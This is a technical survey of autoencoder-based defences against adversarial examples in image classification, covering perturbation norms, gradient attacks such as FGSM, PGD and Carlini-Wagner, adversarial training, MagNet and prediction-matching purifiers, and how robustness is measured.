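# Autoencoder defences against adversarial examples: adversarial training and performance against fixed and changing targets

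## Adversarial examples, autoencoders and the meanings of "target"

An autoencoder defence protects an image classifier from adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The defence places an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce ordinary images, in front of the classifier. In some designs the autoencoder cleans each image before the classifier receives it, and in others it supplies a measurement that the system uses to decide whether to reject the image. Reported protection varies greatly, even for the same defence, because experimenters hold different things fixed when they test it.

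*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that a model labels differently from the original, although a human annotator gives both the same label and the distance between them is below a set threshold. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the colour values of a photograph of a panda by .007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, an object-recognition network, labelled the result a gibbon. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture.

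### Perturbation budgets

An attacker without limits could simply swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. Experiments therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and measure it by a stated norm. For a perturbation $\delta$ with entries $\delta_i$, the general formula is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p=1$ gives the L1 norm, and $p=2$ gives the L2 norm, which is Euclidean distance. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. L0 is the number of pixels that differ.

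CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. On a scale from 0 to 1, a common L-infinity budget for these images is 8/255, about 0.031. The table compares two perturbations, one that changes every value by the full 8/255 and one that turns a single black pixel white.

| Norm | Every value moved by 8/255 | One pixel turned from black to white |
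|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.031 | 1 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| L0 (pixels) | 1,024 | 1 |

The two changes are almost the same size under L2. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 permits only the first, and an L0 budget of one pixel permits only the second, so a budget is meaningless without its norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) notes that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly.

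Budgets also depend on the images. In *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2019) allowed 8/255 for one of their attacks on CIFAR-10 but 0.3, nearly ten times as much, on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The larger budget is less permissive than it looks because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, an MNIST pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and people can still read the digit after large changes in grey level.

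Goodfellow and colleagues also used a linear model, which multiplies the image by a list of weights $w$, to explain why tiny changes can have a large effect. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by $w^\top\delta$. If the attacker moves each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output increases by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. The effect therefore grows with the size of the image, even though the perturbation's L-infinity size stays at $\epsilon$. For the CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, the increase is about $96m$.

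### Three attacks

Most tests of autoencoder defences use one or more of three gradient-based attacks. Let $L(\theta,x,y)$ be the loss of a classifier with parameters $\theta$ on image $x$ with correct label $y$; a higher loss means a worse prediction. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes the image.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

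$$x' = x + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The gradient shows, for each value in the image, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss, and every value then moves by the whole budget $\epsilon$ in that direction. This version is untargeted: any wrong label will do. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label $t$, the target class, lowers the loss for that label instead:

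$$x' = x - \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,t)\big).$$

FGSM takes little compute, but it is a weak attack. When Carlini and Wagner chose target classes at random for MNIST images, FGSM reached the target class for 42% of the images, even though they searched over every step size. An iterated version of FGSM reached the target class for every image.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is that iterated version, usually with a random starting point inside the budget. It repeats

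$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^k + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size, $S$ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows, and the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step has carried it outside. On MNIST Li and colleagues ran 40 steps of 0.01 within the budget of 0.3.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how close PGD comes to the worst perturbation available by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture is less useful for defences that distort the gradients. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye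 and colleagues (2019) warn of this "gradient masking", in which the attack fails because its gradients are useless, although just as many adversarial examples remain within the budget. They recommend adding attacks that need no gradients, and consider it strong evidence of masking if these do better than gradient-based attacks.

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack reverses the problem. FGSM and PGD fix a budget and maximise the damage; CW looks for the smallest perturbation that produces the desired mistake. In its L2 form it solves

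$$\min_\delta\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta)\quad\text{with}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n,$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$, before the final layer turns the scores into probabilities. The inner difference is positive while another class outscores the target class $t$ and negative once $t$ leads. The constant $\kappa$ sets how large a lead the attacker requires. At $\kappa=0$ the image only just crosses into the target class, while a larger $\kappa$ produces a more confident mistake but usually requires a larger perturbation. A binary search picks $c$, which sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and making the attack succeed. The untargeted form replaces $t$ with the correct class and reverses the difference, so the attack succeeds when any other class leads.

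Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for $f$ and found that the quality of the adversarial examples differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier work had suggested most often.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train the classifier on adversarial examples, recomputing them as the classifier changes. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

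$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the most harmful permitted perturbation for each training image under the current parameters. The outer minimization is ordinary training on those perturbed images, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the average harm these worst-case perturbations do. The two steps alternate because each update of $\theta$ makes the previous adversarial examples out of date.

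Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM loss. Their network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner maximisation. Their best networks classified more than 89% of MNIST images and 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

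Li and colleagues put the computational overhead of adversarial training at 10 to 30 times that of normal training. The resulting robustness is in the parameters of one classifier, so the owner of a second classifier must repeat the process. Avoiding this repeated computation is one reason to move the defence into a separate autoencoder, which may itself undergo adversarial training.

### Autoencoders

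A plain autoencoder consists of an encoder $e$, which turns an image $x$ into an internal code, and a decoder $d$, which rebuilds the image from the code as $AE(x)=d(e(x))$. Training minimises the average reconstruction error over ordinary images, commonly the squared distance $\lVert x-AE(x)\rVert_2^2$. The code is usually much smaller than the image, so the network cannot copy its input and has to keep the information that most helps it rebuild typical images. A defender can use the trained autoencoder as a purifier, passing $AE(x)$ to the classifier in place of $x$, or as a detector, rejecting $x$ when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Detection assumes that the autoencoder reconstructs unusual inputs badly.

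Some networks called autoencoders do not have a narrow code. The encoder that Li and colleagues used for MNIST halves the image's height and width twice but keeps 32 channels, so its code has 7 × 7 × 32 = 1,568 numbers, twice as many as the 784 in the image.

A denoising autoencoder receives an image with random noise added and learns to return the clean original. Purification extends this idea to adversarial perturbations, which differ from random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero on a linear model because the changes to individual pixels tend to cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses changes that all push the output in the same direction. When they trained a classifier on noisy images as a control, it still misclassified between 86% and 90% of FGSM examples. An autoencoder that removes random noise well therefore may not remove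 adversarial perturbations.

A variational autoencoder replaces the single code with a probability distribution. Its encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each entry of the code, the network draws a code at random from the corresponding normal distribution, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training adds a penalty to the reconstruction error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the distribution departs from a standard normal one. The penalty keeps the codes of different images in a shared region, so that a randomly drawn code also decodes to something like a real image. The same input gives a slightly different output on each pass unless the user fixes the code at its mean.

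A narrow code blurs images because the autoencoder is trained to minimise squared error. If two photographs of a dog differ only in the position of individual hairs, and the code has no room to record the difference, both produce the same output. The output with the smallest total squared error is the average of the two photographs, in which the hairs are blurred. This loss of detail can remove a small perturbation, which is why the bottleneck appeals to defenders, but it also removes texture that the classifier relies on. Li and colleagues report a significant drop in accuracy on clean images for harder datasets, and they observe that this also limits performance under attack.

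Their remedy was the U-Net, which other researchers had designed for dividing images into regions. It adds skip connections, which carry the output of each encoder layer directly to the decoder layer of the same resolution. Fine detail can then bypass the narrow middle, so the image stays sharp. Perturbations can bypass it too, so a U-Net purifier depends much more on its training than on compression to separate them from the detail.

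### The defended system and the attacker's knowledge

With a purifier $AE$ in front of a classifier $F$, the complete model computes

$$M(x) = F(AE(x)).$$

$F$ is the protected classifier, and $M$, together with any detectors, is the defended system. An attacker can compute a perturbation from either:

$$\delta_1=\arg\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(F(x+\delta),y\big),\qquad \delta_2=\arg\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(F(AE(x+\delta)),y\big).$$

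The experimenter then feeds the perturbed image to $F(AE(\cdot))$ in both cases. The autoencoder may undo $\delta_1$, which fools the classifier alone, but the attacker computes $\delta_2$ against the autoencoder and classifier together. Both networks are differentiable, so the attacker can calculate the gradient through the pair as if they were a single network.

The attacker's knowledge of the defence determines which of the two calculations they can perform. An oblivious attacker does not know that a defence exists and can compute only $\delta_1$. A grey-box attacker knows the design of the defence but not its parameters, and may train a similar autoencoder and hope that the perturbation transfers to the real one. A white-box attacker knows everything and can compute $\delta_2$. A fixed attack replays examples that were computed once, without regard to the defence. An adaptive attack is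 designed and optimised against the particular defence under test.

These levels have other names in the literature, and the names overlap confusingly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses zero, limited and perfect knowledge. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), which describes an early autoencoder defence, calls an attack "blackbox" when the attacker knows every parameter of the protected classifier but not those of the defence. For Li and colleagues, a black-box attacker knows neither set of parameters but may query the defended system and train a substitute on its outputs. They add that many papers claim white-box robustness while reporting results against oblivious attackers.

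Carlini and colleagues argue that tests against an attacker unaware of the defence are a bare minimum and do not show how the defence will perform against later attacks. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which states that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a fresh random draw for each input, provided the secret is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

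### What "target" can mean

In a targeted attack, the target, or target class, is the wrong label $t$ that the attacker tries to obtain. Meng uses this sense but, in the same paper, also calls the protected model the "target classifier". In studies of transfer, an attacker crafts examples on one network and tries them on another, which is called the "target model". Goodfellow and colleagues use "targets" for the correct labels in the training data, almost the opposite of a target class.

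"Target" can also mean the whole defended system, which is what a white-box attacker attacks. That system may change, either because it picks one of several autoencoders at random for each input or because its owner retrains it after learning of an attack. A claim that a defence withstands a "changing target" could thus mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the attacker switched from the label "truck" to "ship", that the owner installed a new classifier behind the old autoencoder, or that the autoencoder itself changed.

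| Kind of test | Held fixed | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of a fixed attack | Adversarial examples and protected classifier | The defence in front of the classifier |
| Choice of target class | Defended system, attack method and budget | The wrong label the attacker aims at |
| Adaptive attack | Defended system and budget | Adversarial examples, optimised against that system |
| Replacement of the classifier | Autoencoder | Protected classifier |
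| Randomised defence | The set or distribution of possible defences | The autoencoder or noise in use for each input |
| Retrained defence | Usually the architecture and clean data | Parameters, and any adversarial examples computed from them |
| Unfamiliar attack | Defended system | Norm, budget or attack method |

This division is not standard in the field, but it organizes meanings that papers mix. The rows can also combine. For example, when an owner replaces the classifier, an experimenter may reuse old adversarial examples or compute new ones against the autoencoder and new classifier together, and the second test is harder. It helps to distinguish a native classifier, which was used in training the autoencoder, from a transfer classifier, which the owner attached afterwards.

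### Measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the system classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robustness, since a better attack may lower it. Experimenters who use several attacks should count an image as safe only if it survives all of them. If one attack succeeds on half the images and another succeeds on the other half, robust accuracy is 50% under each attack alone and zero when both are counted.

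Attack success rate usually covers only images that the system classified correctly to begin with. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the relation for untargeted attacks:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate}).$$

If a system has 90% clean accuracy and an untargeted attack succeeds on 40% of the images it classifies correctly, its robust accuracy is 90% × 60%, or 54%. This calculation doesn't work for targeted attacks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) uses the usual definition, under which a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the target class. If the attacker wants an image of a cat to be labelled a truck and the model labels it a ship, the attack counts as a failure even though the label is wrong. Robust accuracy can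 therefore be low even when the targeted success rate is low.

Mean distortion is the average size of the perturbations that succeeded, and it suits attacks such as CW that have no fixed budget. In their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner attacked an MNIST classifier that its designers had retrained with an extra class for adversarial inputs. The attack succeeded every time, and the mean L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 without the defence to 2.26 with it. The mean can mislead when the attacks being compared have different success rates. In one comparison from their 2016 paper, a version of the attack with a mean distortion of 2.93 succeeded on 18% of images, while another with a mean of 6.03 succeeded on all of them. The first mean is lower only because it excludes the difficult images, on which that version failed.

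A defence's accuracy can collapse at a perturbation budget slightly larger than the one tested, so *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting accuracy or attack success rate over the whole range of budgets. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same curve, extended until the attack succeeds on every image. If it never does, the attack is probably faulty.

Evaluating a detector also requires its false positive rate, the share of clean inputs it wrongly rejects, because a detection rate means little without it. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that detectors trained on adversarial examples could catch 70% of attacks only by also rejecting 40% of clean images.

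Robust accuracy also depends on how rejected inputs are counted. *GAT* (2019), which studies a classifier combined with detectors, counts every rejected adversarial input as handled correctly, as does Meng's definition of a correct decision. Suppose a system receives 100 adversarial images, classifies 30 correctly, rejects 60 and misclassifies 10. By that rule it scores 90%, but its robust accuracy in the ordinary sense is 30%. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) avoids this confusion by reporting "recovered" and "detected" inputs separately, which in this example would be 30% and 60%.

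Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a system robust with rejection at distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier without rejection that is equally robust at $\epsilon/2$. Given an altered image at most $\epsilon/2$ from the original, the new classifier uses the system's label if the detector accepts the image. Otherwise it searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image for any input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. Such an input always exists, because the original image is within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from the original, and within that distance the system labels every accepted input correctly.

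The search is far too slow to run in practice, so the theorem is useful for checking whether a claim is plausible, not for building a classifier. Under the theorem, claiming 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is as strong as claiming 90% without rejection at 4/255. The best classifiers trained without extra data then reached about 79% at 4/255. Tramèr applied the conversion to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known.

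## The case for learning only what clean data look like

A defender cannot know which attack will come next. Adversarial training and detectors that learn to tell adversarial images from clean ones both need examples of some attack, and Meng argues that such defences are specific to the process that generated those examples. Clean images do not depend on the attacker, so an autoencoder that learned from them what legitimate images look like might also stop attacks not yet invented. The defender could put it in front of an existing classifier without retraining the classifier.

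This hope depends on the claim that natural images lie on or near a surface with few dimensions, called the data manifold, and that adversarial examples lie off it.

### The data surface

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. Almost every point in that space looks like static. Photographs occupy a tiny part of it, and a small change in a photograph's brightness, contrast or position produces another, similar photograph.

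In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated how many independent directions such changes have. Their method uses the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. If points lie along a line, doubling the search radius around one of them roughly doubles the number of neighbours; on a flat sheet it quadruples the number, and in $d$ dimensions it multiplies it by $2^d$. They can therefore estimate $d$ from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the radius. Varying the number of neighbours used from 3 to 20 gave estimates of 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 150,528 values per image. They checked the method on artificial images from a generator with ten free inputs, and it gave about ten. They still describe the surface hypothesis as controversial,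 since nobody can be sure that a real dataset is a sample from any surface.

If clean data lie on a surface, that surface is curved. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculated that a flat subspace needs 98 dimensions to capture 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 216 to capture 95%. An autoencoder can follow a curved surface, so it could in principle discard more directions than a flat projection.

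A classifier that has only ever trained on images near the surface learns little about how to behave elsewhere. Melamed and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer networks whose training data lie exactly in a flat subspace. Training adjusts each neuron's weights only along directions in which the data extend, so the weights at right angles to the data keep their random starting values. Suppose that $k$ of the network's $m$ neurons are active for a given image, and that $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions are at right angles to the data. With high probability, the gradient in those $\ell$ directions has a length of at least

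$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

If half the neurons are active and nearly all directions lie off the data, the bound is about 0.5. An attacker can exploit this gradient even though moving along it brings the image no closer to any real image of another class. Starting with smaller weights or penalising large ones reduces the problem.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) compared the images that trained classifiers assign to a class with natural images of that class. They altered random noise until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. By a measure based on variance, the resulting images for a class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural images of the class spread over about 10. A region that spans almost every dimension passes close to every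 image, so a photograph of a dog is always a short distance from an image that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence. Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions had higher robust accuracy.

### Do attacks leave the surface?

Attackers can stay on the surface, but the easiest perturbations leave it. Nobody knows the true surface of a real dataset, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built an artificial dataset by drawing the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and then shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. Because a known formula generated every legitimate image, they could search for the one nearest to each adversarial example, and it was almost always the original image. The perturbations had left the surface nearly at right angles, and a perfect projection back onto it would have undone them.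 A cruder test on real handwritten characters, which approximated the surface from each image's 50 nearest neighbours, gave the same result.

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, found supporting evidence in colour photographs. They trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images only. This network predicts each pixel value from the preceding ones and so assigns a probability to a whole image. Although it had no information about the attacks or the classifier, it gave systematically lower probabilities to images altered by FGSM, an iterated FGSM, CW and DeepFool (which repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one and steps towards the nearest class boundary). When they replaced each altered image with a more probable one nearby before classifying it, accuracy under the strongest of these attacks rose from 32% to 70%.

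Random noise also lowered the probabilities, but it did not damage the classifier's accuracy in the same way. An image can therefore leave the surface without fooling a classifier, so a detector that reacts to distance from the surface will also reject harmless noisy images.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an image has just two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and every clean image has $x_2=0$. The data surface is then the first axis. A classifier computes the score

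$$s(x)=x_1+5x_2$$

and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The 5 has no effect on clean images, so training on them gives no reason to correct it, just as in the networks that Melamed and colleagues studied. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.3, and the autoencoder keeps $x_1$ and sets $x_2$ to zero.

| Clean point | Clean score | Altered point | Score without autoencoder | Score with autoencoder |
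|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.7, −0.3) | 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8 | 0.7 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | (−0.1, −0.3) | −0.1 − 1.5 = −1.6 | −0.1 |

For the point (1, 0), most of the damage comes from the change in $x_2$. The autoencoder removes that change, so the label stays the same. More generally, a positive clean point needs $x_1>1.8$ to be safe without the autoencoder, but only $x_1>0.3$ with it. The lower threshold holds for every attack within the budget, including white-box attacks, because an attacker who knows that the autoencoder discards $x_2$ still cannot change $x_1$ by more than 0.3. The strongest conclusion the surface argument supports is that a perfect projection would resist attacks its designer had never seen.

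The label of (0.2, 0) still flips because the attacker also moved the point along the surface, which the autoencoder isn't trained to undo. Whether the flip is a mistake depends on where the true classes meet. If they meet at $x_1=0$, the attacker has turned the image into a real member of the other class. If they meet at $x_1=-0.2$, the classifier is wrong, and it would also misclassify an unaltered image at the same point. Stutz and colleagues found mistakes like this on real data by altering the internal code of a generative network instead of the pixels. One such change removed the tail of a handwritten 8. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and they class them as failures of generalisation, which an autoencoder cannot repair.

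The example also takes for granted that the autoencoder has learned the right projection. Consider the family

$$r(x_1,x_2)=(x_1+b\,x_2,\ 0).$$

These autoencoders reconstruct every clean point perfectly for any value of $b$, but the useful one has $b=0$. With $b=3$, the altered point (0.7, −0.3) becomes (−0.2, 0), which lies on the data surface but has the wrong label. An autoencoder that copies its input also has zero error on clean data. A good purifier and a useless one can therefore have the same reconstruction error on clean images, so something else in the training has to determine what the autoencoder does to points off the surface.

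### What noise adds to the training

Denoising supplies some of this missing information. Suppose the designer adds independent random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each coordinate and trains $r$ to return the clean point. The mean squared error in the first coordinate is then $(1+b^2)\sigma^2$, which is smallest at $b=0$. Within this family, training on random noise is therefore enough to select the right autoencoder without adversarial examples.

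Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved a general result. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of clean data and the noise is small, the best possible denoising autoencoder computes

$$r(x)\approx x+\sigma^2\,\nabla_x\log p(x).$$

The gradient points towards images that are more typical of the data, so the autoencoder moves its input in that direction. Near a surface, the autoencoder preserves changes along the surface and shrinks changes at right angles to it. This is close to the behaviour assumed in the surface argument, but the theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the ideal function.

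Alain and Bengio also trained real autoencoders on points along a spiral, and some learned the wrong behaviour away from the data. If the training noise is too small, the network receives no inputs far from the data during training and may do anything there; if the noise is too large, it learns a blurred version of the data. Halfway between two arms of the spiral, the pulls towards each arm cancelled out, so the reconstruction error was small although no data lay nearby. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) likewise states that one cannot equate low reconstruction error with high probability. A detector based on that error can therefore miss inputs that lie far from the data.

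### How MagNet works

MagNet applies the surface argument by using detectors to reject inputs that seem far from the surface and a purifier, which Meng calls the reformer, to move the remaining inputs towards it. All the autoencoders train only on clean images.

MagNet's reconstruction-error detectors measure $\lVert x-AE(x)\rVert_p$. To set the rejection threshold, the designer chooses an acceptable false positive rate and runs the detector on clean images held out from training. For MNIST, Meng allowed each of two detectors to reject at most 0.1% of these images. One detector used the L1 norm, which adds up small errors across the whole image, and the other used L2, which gives more weight to large errors at individual pixels.

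Some adversarial images have small reconstruction errors, so MagNet can also compare the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction. If $P=F(x)$ and $Q=F(AE(x))$ are the two lists of class probabilities and $R=(P+Q)/2$ is their average, the detector calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{R_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{R_i}.$$

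The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. A clean image should keep its prediction after reconstruction, but an adversarial image's label often depends on details that the autoencoder changes.

When a classifier is very confident, the divergence between its output probabilities for an image and for the reconstruction can be tiny even if the raw scores differ greatly. For example, with two classes, the raw scores might be 20 and 0 for the image and 10 and 0 for its reconstruction. Both pairs give the first class a probability above 99.99%, and the divergence is only about 0.00002. MagNet therefore divides the raw scores by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities. With $T=10$, the first class has a probability of 88% before reconstruction and 73% after it, and the divergence rises to about 0.018, roughly a thousand times as much.

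MagNet rejects an input if any detector flags it. Otherwise, the reformer reconstructs the input and passes the result to the protected classifier. The prediction-based detectors use the classifier's output at run time, but training the autoencoders doesn't require it.

These autoencoders compress very little. The MNIST reformer halves the image's height and width and keeps three channels, giving 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers in place of 784. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder does not reduce the height or width. It is trained to remove Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.025. Over 3,072 values, this noise typically has an L2 length of about 1.4, compared with 1.74 for a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255. The training images are therefore about as far from the clean images as those produced by a common attack, but in random directions rather than ones an attacker would choose.

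### Results against fixed attacks

On MNIST, MagNet reduced clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1%. On CIFAR-10, where it used one reconstruction-error detector and two prediction detectors, clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8%.

Meng then computed untargeted adversarial examples against the classifier alone and tested them on the same classifier with MagNet in front of it. The table gives the share of these examples handled correctly, counting rejected inputs as correct.

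| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| CW, L-infinity | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| CW, L0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |

The 93.7% figure for CIFAR-10 is higher than MagNet's accuracy on clean images from the same dataset, partly because the scoring rule counts rejecting an altered image as a success but rejecting a clean one as an error.

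MagNet also scored 100% against FGSM on MNIST, but that test was very easy. The perturbation limits were 0.005 and 0.01, 30 to 60 times smaller than the usual 0.3, and the undefended classifier still labelled 96.8% and 91.1% of the images correctly. The CW results are much stronger evidence that the autoencoders had learned something useful, because that attack caused the undefended classifier to fail every time.

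### The dip at medium confidence

An attacker can change how confidently a classifier mislabels CW examples by adjusting $\kappa$, the lead that the wrong class must have over the other classes. Meng tested MagNet on CIFAR-10 with values of $\kappa$ from 0 to 100. Performance was high at both ends of this range and lower in the middle.

At low confidence, the perturbation is small and the image remains near the data surface, so the detectors often miss it, but the reformer can usually restore the correct label. At high confidence, the perturbation is larger and the reformer fails more often, but the reconstruction error is large enough for a detector to reject the image. At intermediate confidence, some perturbations are too strong for the reformer but too small for the detectors.

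Even there, MagNet handled more than 80% of the examples correctly. On MNIST it stayed above 99% at every confidence level from 0 to 40. Prediction detectors with a low temperature worked better on low-confidence examples, and those with a high temperature worked better on high-confidence ones, which is a reason to use both.

An iterated L2 attack on CIFAR-10 shows a similar pattern. MagNet scored 76.3% at a budget of 0.25 and 83.3% at 0.5. It did better at the larger budget because its detectors caught more of the images. Testing a defence with detectors only at the largest budget can therefore miss the most successful attack.

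Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *DAFAR*, reported that on MNIST no single threshold on reconstruction error separates all clean images from all adversarial ones, especially when the perturbations are small. Their detector also trains only on clean data, but it uses the early layers of the protected classifier as the encoder. A perturbation that disrupts those layers enough to change the label should therefore also spoil the reconstruction. However, the classifier and the decoder have to train together, so the owner cannot add the defence to a finished classifier.

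Meng acknowledged that MagNet's good results might only reflect how weak the available attacks were. An attacker who knew the reformer's parameters could already defeat it, so Meng proposed choosing among several autoencoders at random.

### Matching predictions instead of pixels

Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, kept the clean training data but rejected the usual training objective. An autoencoder that learns to reproduce pixels accurately, they argued, may reproduce the perturbation as well. The attacker wants to change the classifier's output, so the training should concentrate on that output. They froze the classifier $F$ and trained the autoencoder to minimise

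$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(x)\,\Vert\,F(AE(x))\big)=\sum_i F(x)_i\log\frac{F(x)_i}{F(AE(x))_i}.$$

The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's predictions for an image and for its reconstruction. Training needs no correct labels and no adversarial examples. The reconstruction does not have to resemble the image, and on CIFAR-10 it can look like noise and still be classified correctly. Vacanti and Van Looveren suggest that a perturbation designed for the area around the original image loses its effect when the autoencoder moves the image elsewhere.

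The same divergence serves as a detection score. If it exceeds a threshold, the system uses the label of the reconstruction; otherwise it uses the label of the original input. Seldon's documentation for the published software, *Adversarial Auto-Encoder*, lists a default weight of zero for the pixel reconstruction error. It also suggests setting the threshold so that about 5% of the training images exceed it, since the classifier may have misclassified some of them.

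Vacanti and Van Looveren compared the two objectives under attacks computed against the classifier alone. SLIDE is an iterative attack with perturbations measured in the L1 norm.

| Dataset and classifier | Attack | Clean accuracy, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Trained to match pixels | Trained to match predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CW | 99.3% | 0.6% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | CW | 80.2% | 0.0% | 60.2% | 75.5% |
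| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | CW | 93.2% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | SLIDE | 93.2% | 0.0% | 16.6% | 81.6% |

The new objective makes little difference on MNIST but a very large one for ResNet-56, a deep image classifier. Two additions improved the ResNet-56 result under the CW attack slightly further. Sharpening the classifier's probabilities during training raised it to 81.4%, and matching a hidden layer's output as well as the final prediction raised it to 81.5%.

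The reason for the large difference is less clear. With the pixel-matching autoencoder, ResNet-56 scored between 16.1% and 16.6% under every attack, including FGSM at three budgets. This nearly constant score suggests that the autoencoder blurred the photographs too badly for ResNet-56 to recognise them, because accuracy should vary with the attack if surviving perturbations were the main problem. MagNet's autoencoders also learned to match pixels, but they compressed CIFAR-10 images far less and preserved most of the accuracy on clean images.

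The new objective also does not force an autoencoder to remove perturbations, because one that copied every image exactly would have a divergence of zero. The narrow code prevents exact copying. Vacanti and Van Looveren's MNIST autoencoder reduces each image to ten numbers, and Seldon's example for colour images uses 40. The autoencoder has to use this small capacity for whatever determines the classifier's prediction, so it depends on one particular classifier, unlike MagNet's autoencoders.

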